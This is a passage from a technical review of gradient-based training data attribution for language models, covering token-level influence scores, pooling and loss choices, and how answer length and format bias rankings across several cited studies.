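Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, tested whether adding the effects of changing individual prompt tokens predicts the effect of changing several together. They used 200 math problems and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For every response token in a training example, they measured how well its gradient lined up with a direction meant to improve the model on held-out problems. They then replaced tokens in the prompt, keeping its length the same, and recorded how that alignment changed.

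They replaced random sets of 2 to 32 tokens all at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of replacing each token alone. In a second test, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the prompt.

| Agreement between summed and joint effects | 2 tokens | 32 tokens | 10% of prompt | 90% of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (0 is perfect, 1 is the maximum) | 0.213 | 0.619 | 0.392 | 0.711 |
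| Cosine similarity | 0.906 | 0.525 | 0.741 | 0.458 |
| Rank correlation | 0.795 | 0.481 | 0.645 | 0.432 |
| Overlap in top quarter of response tokens | 0.820 | 0.601 | 0.720 | 0.550 |

The error is the total difference between the two sets of effects, divided by their combined size. If the two sets differed only in scale, an error of 0.213 would mean one was about 1.5 times as large as the other, and 0.619 would mean about 4.2 times. The sizes of the effects therefore become unreliable quite quickly as more tokens are replaced. The ranking stays more reliable, and even with 32 tokens replaced, the top quarters overlap by 60%, compared with about 25% by chance.

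This tests tokens as inputs fairly directly, since real replacement tokens are closer to an edited document than zero embeddings are. It doesn't apply to target erasure, because dropping the losses on two tokens within a single training update removes exactly the sum of their gradients. Those effects could still interact over a whole training run, but Wu and colleagues computed all their gradients at one checkpoint, so the non-additivity they measured comes from how the network processes text before any further learning.

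### What a token score can be trusted for

Token scores are fairly reliable for finding which part of a long document accounts for its estimated influence. Grosse and colleagues recommend the position score for roughly this purpose, at the level of sentences or paragraphs. At that scale the one-token offset hardly matters, and a score on a period that reflects the whole clause still identifies the right clause. The target score is better for finding which prediction the model learned from, because it corresponds to a change a developer can make, keeping a word in the text without training the model to predict it.

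A token score can't be more reliable than the document score it divides up. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but some did not contain the fact or construction. A heatmap of one of these examples would still highlight some words, and a reader could easily invent a reason why those words mattered.

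I would not use token scores to predict the effect of deleting a word, and especially not of deleting thirty. It's safer to edit the passage and recompute its document score. Grosse and colleagues point out that this takes little compute once the much larger calculation for the query is done, since each edited passage then needs only a new training gradient.

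## Experiments in which the responsible documents are known

Researchers can measure dilution directly when they have added the documents containing a fact to the training data themselves. They then know which documents the model learned the fact from, so they can score every document using different ways of pooling its tokens and count how often they identify the right documents with each method.

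### An early test on labeled words

In *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022) studied models that label each word in a text, for instance as part of the name of a person, place or organization. In a standard collection of news stories, annotators had often mislabeled the city in a soccer club's name as a location, and models trained on it made the same mistake. Tracing one such mistake requires measuring how a few training labels influence the prediction for a few test words, which Jain and colleagues call segment influence. In their experiments, the training segment was always a single token.

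The paper defines the exact effect of a training label as the change in loss on a chosen test word when the model is retrained without that label. The training text itself stays in place, so this is very close to erasing a token as a target. Retraining was feasible only for a small linear model. The test used 20 mislabeled test words and the 20 most influential training words for each, and removed those 400 labels one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.89. For the larger model, the paper dropped the Hessian and used only the final layer's gradients, so the check doesn't fully cover the version of the method used there.

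They then inserted an artificial token into 10% of the training examples, and the model learned to label whatever word followed it as a person. For every affected test word, the training word with the highest segment influence was next to an inserted token. When influence was computed for whole examples, the top-ranked example contained the token only 26.3% of the time.

Another dataset, of medical abstracts, had a real inconsistency, because annotators only sometimes counted the dose as part of a treatment. For each dose that the model mislabeled, Jain and colleagues checked whether the most helpful and most harmful training examples exposed the contradiction. The examples did so in 35.4% of cases with whole-example influence and 97.9% with segment influence. A simple search for similar words, which compared the closest match with the same label to the closest with a different label, reached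 87.5%. So most of the improvement came from comparing single words rather than from the influence calculation.

Pooling did much less damage when club names were mislabeled throughout 20 soccer reports. Whole-example influence found these reports almost as well as segment influence did. A soccer report probably names several clubs, so the same error occurs many times and still shows after averaging. Segment influence in this test averaged only each training word's ten highest influences on the test words, an early form of top-k pooling, but over the query's words.

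### Teaching a model invented facts

Yu and colleagues ran a larger test on ordinary running text with their benchmark, CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about invented facts. No other text states these facts, so the model can only have learned them from a known set of documents.

In the function task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same value for every input. The function's name and its value are both new tokens in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in formats such as tutorials, unit tests and cheat sheets, each 109 to 170 words long. A query reads "The output of f7(67) is", and the answer is one token. No document contains the phrase "the output of".

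A harder version adds one distractor per document. The distractor for f7 reads "The output of g7(x) is v7", with a number in place of x. It copies the query's wording and ends with the right answer but describes a different function.

The routing task teaches rules for sending objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. For example, a suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap, regardless of whether it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document lists eight worked cases and states the rule. The query describes a new combination of properties and uses a noun that never appears in the documents, such as "valise".

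The main experiments use 50 facts, each with 1 to 50 documents. With five or more documents per fact, the models answered every function query correctly when there were no distractors. With distractors, average accuracy ranged from 78% to 99%. Accuracy on routing rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with 50. With one document, the models were close to guessing, so Yu and colleagues left that case out.

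The experiments measure success by recall at N, where N is the number of documents that state a fact and recall is the share of them that rank in the top N. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

### How whole-document scores did

Repeating a fact in more documents made the gradient methods worse at finding them:

| Recall, by documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
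| Functions: TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Functions: EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Functions: BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors: TRAK | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With distractors: EK-FAC | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| With distractors: BM25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

On the routing task, no gradient method got above 0.32, while BM25 found every document.

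These tests favor BM25 because a function's name appears in both the query and its documents, and a rule's documents share its property words with the query. Jiao and colleagues removed this kind of help by replacing the correct answers in some training examples with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, and tracing the resulting errors. With a 1-billion-parameter model, BM25 then placed 31% of the supporting examples in the top 50, and LESS placed 50%. Still, BM25's perfect scores on CATT show that the evidence is plainly in the text and that the gradient methods miss it.

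Pooling can't explain all of the decline across the table. TRAK compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and when Yu and colleagues raised this to 126,976, its recall at 50 documents per fact rose from 0.07 to 0.51. They also kept the length of training roughly fixed as they added documents, so a model was trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50.

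### Changing the loss as well as the pooling

As remedies, Yu and colleagues tried top-k pooling, mostly with the top ten tokens, and a different loss for computing a training document's gradients.

The usual token loss, $-\log p$, also goes by the name cross-entropy. The replacement is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is still the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Differentiating both with respect to the parameters gives

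$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

$$\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big) = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p\,(1-p)}$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The cross-entropy and negative log-odds gradients point the same way, but the cross-entropy gradient is scaled by $1-p$, so it shrinks to zero as the token's probability $p$ approaches 1. The length of the negative log-odds gradient, measured at the model's raw output scores, stays between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ however confident the model is. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to a function's value and 0.2 to a filler word. The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 for the value and 0.8 for the filler, so switching from negative log-odds to cross-entropy multiplies the filler's weight relative to the value's by 80.

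Confidence is extreme in CATT because the models have practically memorized the documents. In the version with distractors, the average token probability was above 0.99 in the documents that state the facts, and only about 0.8 in the distractors. TRAK already uses log-odds, but its factor of one minus that average gives a distractor some 20 to 30 times the weight of a correct document. Without this factor, TRAK's recall with one document per fact was 0.85 instead of 0.01. (It still fell to zero at 50 documents.)

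The new loss also changes what the influence function estimates. With the loss used in training, it estimates the effect of further training on a document, and further training on a memorized token would have very little effect. Negative log-odds leaves out how well the model already predicts the token, so it is better suited to finding where the model learned a fact than to predicting what another pass over the document would change.

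### How much each change contributed

These are the results for the plain dot product of gradients, with 50 documents per fact and one trained model per task:

| Recall | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

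Yu and colleagues show the distractor result most prominently, since neither change alone is enough and both together give a perfect score. Across six methods, making both changes raised average recall by 35 percentage points (TrackStar) to 72 percentage points (the plain dot product).

But in the function task without distractors, changing the loss was enough for the average over some 240 tokens to identify every correct document, because the new loss did not suppress the tokens that the model had learned best. Much of the apparent pooling problem therefore came from the loss.

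Top-k pooling does little by itself because it helps only if the highest-scoring tokens are the relevant ones, and under cross-entropy they mostly weren't. In the function task, the answer token took up between 0.2 and 1.3 times its expected share of the top ten positions under cross-entropy, and between 5 and 11 times its share under negative log-odds. In one routing document, the names of items scored highest under cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under negative log-odds, the words "Cedar" and "Birch" scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

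Pooling still matters when there are distractors, though partly for a reason that has nothing to do with dilution. A distractor is about 12 tokens long, and the documents average around 240. Averaging over all tokens divides a distractor's total by 12 and a document's total by 240. The appendix of the CATT paper also gives results for adding up the token scores without dividing. Here are the figures for two methods, averaged over the numbers of documents per fact:

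| Task and method | Cross-entropy: average | Sum | Top 10 | Log-odds: average | Sum | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, dot product | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
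| Routing, dot product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

With distractors and the new loss, a plain sum raises the dot product from 0.05 to 0.85, most of the way to the top-ten result. A sum keeps every irrelevant token, so the improvement can't come from removing noise.

Top-k pooling favors longer documents even when $k$ is smaller than the shortest document, because the ten highest of 240 noisy scores will usually have a higher average than the ten highest of 12. Yu and colleagues' claim that it doesn't depend on length in that case is therefore not quite right. Summing the scores also favors longer documents, and the correct documents in this task are the long ones.

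The clearest evidence of dilution therefore comes from the function task without distractors, where all the documents have similar lengths. EK-FAC's recall under cross-entropy rose from 0.59 to 0.89 when it kept only the top ten tokens. No other method gained nearly as much from pooling alone, and the others' recall stayed at 0.22 or below on both function tasks.

EK-FAC might be the exception because its curvature correction enlarges gradients in directions where they are usually small, restoring some of what the factor $1-p$ takes away. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LoGra applies a curvature correction to compressed gradients and barely improved.

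TrackStar, by contrast, did slightly worse with top-k pooling: with distractors and the new loss, its recall was 0.18 for whole documents and 0.13 for the top ten tokens. Top-k pooling doesn't remove TrackStar's division by gradient length. Yu and colleagues suspect that this division favors short documents, which would include the distractors, but they haven't checked.

The best number of tokens to keep, $k$, depends on the task. For the functions, recall stayed high over a broad range of small $k$ and fell gradually as $k$ increased. Routing needed a larger $k$. With the new loss, EK-FAC's recall on routing was 0.47 for the top three tokens, 0.55 for the top ten and 0.48 for all of them, so keeping only three was no better than keeping all. The evidence for a routing rule is spread over the sentence that states it and eight worked cases, whereas a function's value is a single token that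 the document repeats.

### Retraining without the top-ranked documents

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact. To test whether those documents affect the model, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of facts from encyclopedia abstracts. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced the benchmark and found that BM25 beat both gradient and embedding methods at finding the source sentences. In that paper, TracIn worked better with the model before fine-tuning than after. Fine-tuning may have made the answers so probable that their gradients became small, though there may be other reasons.

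The test follows the one by Park and colleagues. Yu and colleagues chose 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned from about 1.56 million training examples. They removed up to 11,522 examples, the number labeled as stating one of the 50 facts. Then they retrained the model from eight random seeds and compared the retrained models with ones retrained on all the data. The models retrained on all the data got 86% of the 50 facts right on average.

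| Examples removed (11,522 in each case) | Fall in accuracy, all tokens | Fall in accuracy, top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 8 points | – |
| TRAK, log-odds without the extra factor | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 30 | 34 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 46 |
| Dot product, cross-entropy | 7 | 12 |
| Dot product, log-odds | 22 | 23 |
| BM25 | 15 | – |
| Examples labeled as stating the facts | 9 | – |

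*Standard errors are between 2 and 5 points. TRAK's compression mixes the tokens together, so it has no top-ten version.*

Changing the loss helped every method and increased TRAK's effect fivefold. Top-k pooling had little effect, as switching to the top ten tokens raised or lowered the result by at most six points at any removal size.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the benefit of top-k pooling depends on how widely influence is spread within a document. The design of this benchmark probably adds to the difference. Its training examples come from single sentences with a gap to fill, and the loss covers only the answer, so it excludes most of the irrelevant predictions that would dilute a long document's score.

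The retraining results also qualify the earlier comparison between TRAK and BM25. Park and colleagues found that removing the examples TRAK ranked highest did much more damage than removing BM25's. However, they removed the top 500 examples for each fact, and because these lists overlap to different degrees, the total number removed varied by method. In Yu and colleagues' runs, the same rule would have removed between 4,800 and 18,200 examples, depending on the method. Yu and colleagues instead removed equal numbers, and they computed TRAK from one trained model, whereas Park and colleagues averaged over several. The published version of TRAK beat BM25 by five or six points when they removed 2,000 or 5,000 examples, but fell seven points behind when they removed 11,522. With the new loss, TRAK was well ahead of BM25 at all three sizes.

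### Finding the source and finding the cause

Removing every example labeled as stating the 50 facts lowered the model's score by only 9 points. BM25's selection contained 76% of those examples. EK-FAC's best selection contained 28%, so it ranks lower on recall, but removing it did three times as much damage.

Jiao and colleagues found the same conflict on their own version of this benchmark. With the same 1-billion-parameter model as before, BM25 placed 78% of the supporting examples in the top 50, against 17% for LESS. They then retrained the model without each method's top ten examples. It answered correctly 49% of the time without BM25's choices and 37% without LESS's.

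Some of the extra damage is not specific to the queried facts. When Yu and colleagues removed the examples that EK-FAC chose with the new loss, accuracy also fell by about 15 points on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces when the query was about a birthplace. Accuracy on other kinds of facts changed by at most four points. The chosen examples evidently include many from which the model learns what sort of answer a question calls for. These examples affect the model's answer, but few people would call them the source of the fact.

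The same ambiguity affects CATT's distractors. Recall counts every distractor near the top of the ranking as an error, but each distractor ends in the correct answer token, and distractors are the only training documents that use the query's wording. A model could well have learned from them how to respond to "The output of", and a high influence score would then be correct. Measuring the effect of the distractors on individual answers would require retraining the CATT models without them, one fact at a time.

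### How far the results extend

All of CATT's answers are single tokens, so the experiments leave the pooling of long answers untested.

Fine-tuning also left the models in an unusual state. The original model scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while three fine-tuned versions that Yu and colleagues tested, one per task, scored between 19.7% and 33.9%. Such heavy memorization is what makes the factor $1-p$ so small. A model in pretraining sees most documents once or a few times and is much less sure of their tokens, so I expect the change of loss to matter less there. The change still helped on FTRACE-TREX, where the model made only about five passes over its data, which is some reassurance.

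Choosing $k$ is difficult in practice. Yu and colleagues could see that ten tokens worked well because they knew which documents were correct. Someone tracing a real model's output can't check their choice this way, and the routing results show that a bad choice can cancel the benefit. The extra computation is less of a problem, since token scores added about 45% to the running time of EK-FAC on 2,500 documents.

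Pretraining experiments suggest that dilution within documents is only part of the difficulty. Sindlinger and colleagues scored individual sentences, which leaves little room for dilution, and the methods still did poorly on facts. For a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at best 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%, and far more of the top sentences mentioned only one half.

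They also had trouble establishing which sentences were responsible. The Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the facts that its training data supported right. A second model, trained without the supporting sentences, failed on 261 of these but still got the other 400 or so right.

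## Length and format as sources of apparent relationships

A training example can rank highly because its answer is short or has the same format as the query's answer, even if it has nothing else in common with the query. Both problems often arise in instruction tuning, when a model learns to respond to requests by training on example prompts and answers. Those answers range from a single letter to hundreds of words, whereas developers usually cut pretraining text into sequences of equal length.

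### Why short answers rank too high

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, tried to select the 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples that would most improve a model on a chosen benchmark. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of a few questions from the benchmark. Each example's loss was the mean over its answer tokens, and they found that examples with longer answers had smaller gradients.

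Averaging explains at least part of this. Suppose each token's gradient is a part $\mu$ that the whole answer shares, plus independent noise of total variance $\sigma^2$. The mean gradient $\bar g$ over $T$ tokens then has an expected squared size of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar g\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

As an answer gets longer, the noise averages out and only the shared part remains. Xia and colleagues outline this explanation but doubt that the noise is independent, because the words in an answer are related.

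The extra noise spreads out the scores of short answers without raising their average, which matters when only the top-ranked answers are considered. Suppose token scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score has a standard deviation of 0.32 for a 10-token answer and 0.10 for a 100-token answer. In a pool with 1,000 of each, about 100 of the short answers and none of the long ones would score above 0.4, so the top 5% would consist almost entirely of short answers.

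To correct for this, Xia and colleagues replaced the dot product with the cosine. They tested both on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), TydiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning problems that the model solves step by step):

| Benchmark score (average tokens per selected answer) | Random 5% | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
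| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Data selected with the dot product did slightly worse than random data on two of the three benchmarks. The cosine improved all three scores and brought the examples selected for BBH back to a normal length. The examples selected for MMLU stayed very short, perhaps because MMLU's own answers are single letters.

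Xia and colleagues regarded the cosine as a workaround. They thought it would be better to choose individual tokens within each example, since some tokens help and others don't, but they considered this computationally intractable at the time.

### What the cosine leaves uncorrected

The cosine still depends on sequence length, and the effect varies with how many tokens are relevant. In this invented comparison, every relevant token contributes 1 in the query's direction. In the first pair of columns, only one token is relevant, and the others have gradients of norm 1 at right angles to the query and to each other. In the second pair, every token is relevant and also carries noise of norm 1 in its own direction.

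| Score | One relevant token: 4-token text | 100-token text | All tokens relevant: 4-token text | 100-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

When only one token is relevant, the short text's mean score is 25 times the long text's, and its cosine score is still 5 times as high. When every token is relevant, the long text has a slightly higher cosine score. The cosine is higher when a text's tokens all contribute in the same direction, and a four-token fragment has few tokens that could contribute in other directions.

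Text length seems to have affected the rankings that Sindlinger and colleagues report. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the sentences ranked among the ten most influential for a fact were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments mentioned one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to the scaling of every gradient to a norm of one, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by rerunning the ranking without the scaling.

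### The cost of starting and stopping

Short answers also have a higher average loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* while searching for harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety training. In the Dolly dataset, the 1,000 shortest answers, of 4 to 9 tokens, had losses between 2 and 12. Answers of 40 to 49 tokens and the longest answers mostly had losses between 1 and 4.

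Wang and colleagues trace the difference to two tokens. The first token of any answer is hard to predict because an answer can begin in many ways. The last token marks the end, and it has a high loss in a short answer because the model has learned mainly from longer ones and assigns a low probability to ending early. Suppose the first token has a loss of 5, the end marker 8, and each of the four tokens in between 1.5. The average is 3.2. In a 200-token answer with the same first token and a loss of 1.5 everywhere else, the average is only 1.5.

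These high losses produce large gradients, which distorted the risk scores. Without normalization, the 1,000 examples with the highest scores had answers averaging 12 tokens. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on groups from different parts of the ranking, the damage to safety did not fall steadily with the score. They also grouped examples by length alone, and the group with the shortest answers did the least damage. Harmful requests succeeded against that model 1.82% of the time.

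Wang and colleagues correct the scores by scaling the update in each part of the network to the same size, but such scaling can't change the direction of an update. Every answer ends with the same end-marker token, so two short answers on unrelated subjects may both teach the model to stop early, and their gradients would look similar even after normalization.

### Tokens with large gradients

A few tokens can also dominate the gradient of a longer text. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, trained models on biographies of invented people, asked them for details such as a phone number or date of birth, and tried to trace each correct answer to its source biography. Existing methods kept returning texts that contained tokens with very large gradients, yet retraining without those texts sometimes barely changed the model's parameters.

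Their adjusted influence function scales every token's gradient to length one before adding, and then scales the total as well:

$$\text{score} = \nabla L(q)\cdot u\Big(\sum_t u(g_t)\Big),\qquad u(v)=\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The improvement on this task was enormous:

| Correct biography ranked first | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 5.6% | 1.5% |
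| Cosine | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| EK-FAC | 9.3% | 25.9% |
| Each token scaled | 94.1% | 68.1% |
| Each token and the total scaled | 95.6% | 78.8% |

Scaling the gradient of the whole text, as the cosine does, barely helps, because the tokens with large gradients have already determined its direction. Scaling each token's gradient works much better, probably because it gives well-learned tokens about as much weight as surprising ones. The log-odds loss that Yu and colleagues used on their invented facts probably helps for the same reason.

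Retraining supports the result. For the correct answers that Liu and Yang checked, leaving out the expected biography always had a larger effect than leaving out any other. In a harder version, where the model had to work out a birth date from the name of a festival, the expected biography had the largest effect in only 13% of the cases with correct answers. The adjusted method still found that biography 50% of the time with the larger GPT-2 model, but this mostly measures how well the method finds the source of the information, which was often not the strongest influence.

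Liu and Yang's theoretical argument is less convincing than the retraining examples. They prove that the possible error in an influence estimate grows with the size of the gradient, and in a small digit classifier the actual error grew roughly in proportion to it. But the error would also grow this way if every estimate were off by the same percentage, so this doesn't show that tokens with large gradients are overestimated relative to the others.

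Liu and Yang also tested the methods on 100 passages of Chinese web text, using part of each passage as the query. When the query began at the first token, the cosine and EK-FAC did about as well as the adjusted method. When it began 64 tokens in, their accuracy dropped while the adjusted method's held up. Liu and Yang explain that the largest gradients occur mainly in the first few tokens, which the query and its source shared in the first test. The other methods apparently succeeded in that test largely by matching the openings.

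### Two ways to average a training batch

A short example's high score may be correct, depending on how the developers averaged the training loss. Take a batch of $B$ sequences, where sequence $i$ has $T_i$ tokens with losses $\ell_{it}$. They can average over all the tokens at once, or within each sequence first:

$$L_{\text{token}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{it},\qquad L_{\text{sequence}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{it}$$

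*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with a 5-token sequence whose losses add up to 14 and a 10-token sequence whose losses add up to 19. The token average is $33/15 = 2.2$ and the sequence average is $(2.8+1.9)/2 = 2.35$. The two totals are close, but the weights behind them differ:

| | Weight of each token, 5-token sequence | Weight of each token, 10-token sequence | Longer sequence's share of the weight |
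|---|---|---|---|
| Token average | 0.067 | 0.067 | 67% |
| Sequence average | 0.100 | 0.050 | 50% |

The choice between averaging the training loss over tokens and over sequences changes what the model learns from a long document, so it changes the document's true influence as well as any estimate of it. If a 2,000-token document and a 20-token document have the same average influence per token, removing the long one would have 100 times the effect of removing the short one in a model trained with the token average, but the same effect in a model trained with the sequence average. Summing each document's token scores therefore ranks documents correctly for the token average, and taking the mean of those scores ranks them correctly for the sequence average. Cosine similarity matches neither, because it would fit a procedure that scaled every example's gradient to length one, which developers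 don't normally do.

A single model can be trained with both kinds of averaging. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes fine-tuning first with an average over all output tokens and then with an average within each conversation to reduce the dominance of long outputs. In the first stage, a 10,000-token answer would carry 100 times the weight of a 100-token answer in the same batch, while in the second stage both would carry the same weight. A researcher tracing this model's behavior to its training data would need to score the stages separately.

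Even with the token average, a document's weight can depend on the other documents in its batch. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of language models for speech, points out that averaging within each batch gives each token more weight in batches with fewer tokens. A token in a batch of 1,000 tokens gets four times the weight of one in a batch of 4,000. Dividing by a fixed number instead removes this difference. The fourfold ratio applies to the loss, and the resulting parameter updates can differ by another ratio because Adam-family optimizers rescale each update using past gradients.

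Xia and colleagues say the preference for short examples was not a failure of the influence formula, since a training step on a short answer does tend to be larger with a mean loss. The selected data still performed badly, and they suggest that a model trained only on short answers can't learn to write long ones. The formula also scores each example separately, so its scores don't reflect that the thousandth short answer probably teaches the model little that the first 999 did not. They also found that a lower loss on the benchmark questions didn't always mean a higher benchmark score.

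### Separating the format from the task

Benchmarks tend to use one answer format each, so it is hard to tell whether two gradients are similar because of the task or the format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* varies the two independently. It takes questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school math, science and code output, and rewrites them in seven answer formats: true/false, yes/no, four kinds of multiple choice with different labels (such as A–D or 1–4), and JSON. This produces 35 datasets.

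They computed gradients for 64 examples from each dataset and averaged the cosines over all pairs of examples from two datasets, $A$ and $B$. Noise in the individual gradients lowers this average $\hat c(A,B)$, so they corrected it using the average cosines within each dataset, $c_A$ and $c_B$:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

If examples within each dataset had an average cosine of 0.1, for instance, an average of 0.04 between the datasets would become 0.4.

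The corrected cosine was near 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same type of format, but near 0 between versions of the same benchmark in different types of format, about the same as between datasets with neither in common. The pattern held in eight models from four families, and from the earliest pretraining checkpoints to the fine-tuned models. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain it, because the researchers left out the parameters that represent individual words, and multiple-choice formats with different labels still aligned.

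The near-zero result mostly concerns different questions from the same benchmark. Two sets of 64 examples make 4,096 pairs, and at most 64 of those match a question with its own rewrite. If all 64 had a cosine of 0.5, the uncorrected average would rise by less than 0.01. So two math problems look unrelated when their answers have different formats, but a gradient might still match a particular fact across formats. Fact tracing requires that kind of match.

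The study used the mean loss over the answer throughout, so it doesn't show whether token scores would remove the effect. They probably wouldn't for multiple choice and true/false, because the answer is only about one token long and there is almost nothing to average. They are more likely to remove it for JSON, where the brackets and labels are separate tokens from the answer.

### The formats that LESS selected

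The same researchers then examined the data that Xia and colleagues selected with the cosine. They labeled the answer formats using rules that agreed with human labels on 27 of 30 examples, and compared each format's share of the selection with its share of the whole pool.

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of pool | Over-representation | Implied share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
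| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought (written-out reasoning) | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

The BBH figure falls to 1.7 if every example from the pool's chain-of-thought source counts as that format.

Each selection favors the benchmark's own format, but format clearly isn't the only factor. LESS selected 5% of the pool, so over-representation by a factor of 3.7 means it took only about 18% of the letter answers. The MMLU selection contained long answers at only a fifth of their usual rate, so much of the apparent preference for letter answers may be a preference for short ones.

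Xia and colleagues concluded that LESS selects examples that use the right reasoning skills, not just ones with similar surface features. In one of their illustrations, the target is a question in Bengali about when Bengal was divided. Other methods selected Bengali texts with different tasks, while LESS selected an English question about a passage on quantum computers. The task matches, but so does the format, as the answers are "1905" and "1998". An example like this can't show whether LESS selected the question for its task or its format.

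*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports a similar pattern from reading through the nearest neighbors of individual examples. Gradient-based neighbors often had similar structure or similar kinds of answers but few words in common. Some groups contained both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which are unrelated topics. Schoenegger and Roth take this as evidence that gradients capture behavior. "Behavior" is a more favorable description than "format", but the two are hard to distinguish in short, standard replies. These groupings also appeared with a separate text-embedding model that uses no gradients, so pooled gradients can't be the whole cause.

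### False relationships and wrong descriptions

A relationship between a training example and a query is false if training on the example wouldn't have the effect its score implies. The texts that Liu and Yang removed with almost no effect are the clearest case. A short answer that ranks highly only because of a mean loss is another, if the developers trained with the token average.

Format usually differs from length because its influence can be real. *Form Over Content* acknowledges that training on data in the matching format often improves benchmark scores, and it disputes only the explanation for LESS's gains. A model that has practiced answering with a letter may well do better on MMLU, but it is a mistake to describe that as learning the subject or the reasoning. The distinction matters when someone uses the selected data for a purpose with a different format, such as writing an essay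 on the same subject.

Retraining without certain examples can show whether they affect a model's score, but not why. If removing 1,000 letter-answer examples lowers the MMLU score, a researcher should also remove 1,000 others of the same format and length and compare the results.

Sindlinger and colleagues used a cheaper control that needs no retraining. They paired each correct sentence $s^+$ with an incorrect version $s^-$, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and ranked each training example $z$ by the difference in its influence on the two:

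$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-)$$

An example that only teaches the form of the sentence should help both versions about equally, so its influence largely cancels when the two influences are subtracted. For facts and two of the four grammatical constructions, ranking by this difference gave results close to the ordinary ranking, which suggests that shared form had not distorted the results much. But the subtraction was essential for reflexives like "himself" and for words like "anymore" that need a negative context. The same method could be applied to a multiple-choice query by subtracting the influence on a wrong letter from the influence on the right one. It requires knowing which answer is right, and it can't correct for the length of the training example, which scales both terms equally.

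## Token-level influence observed in pretrained models

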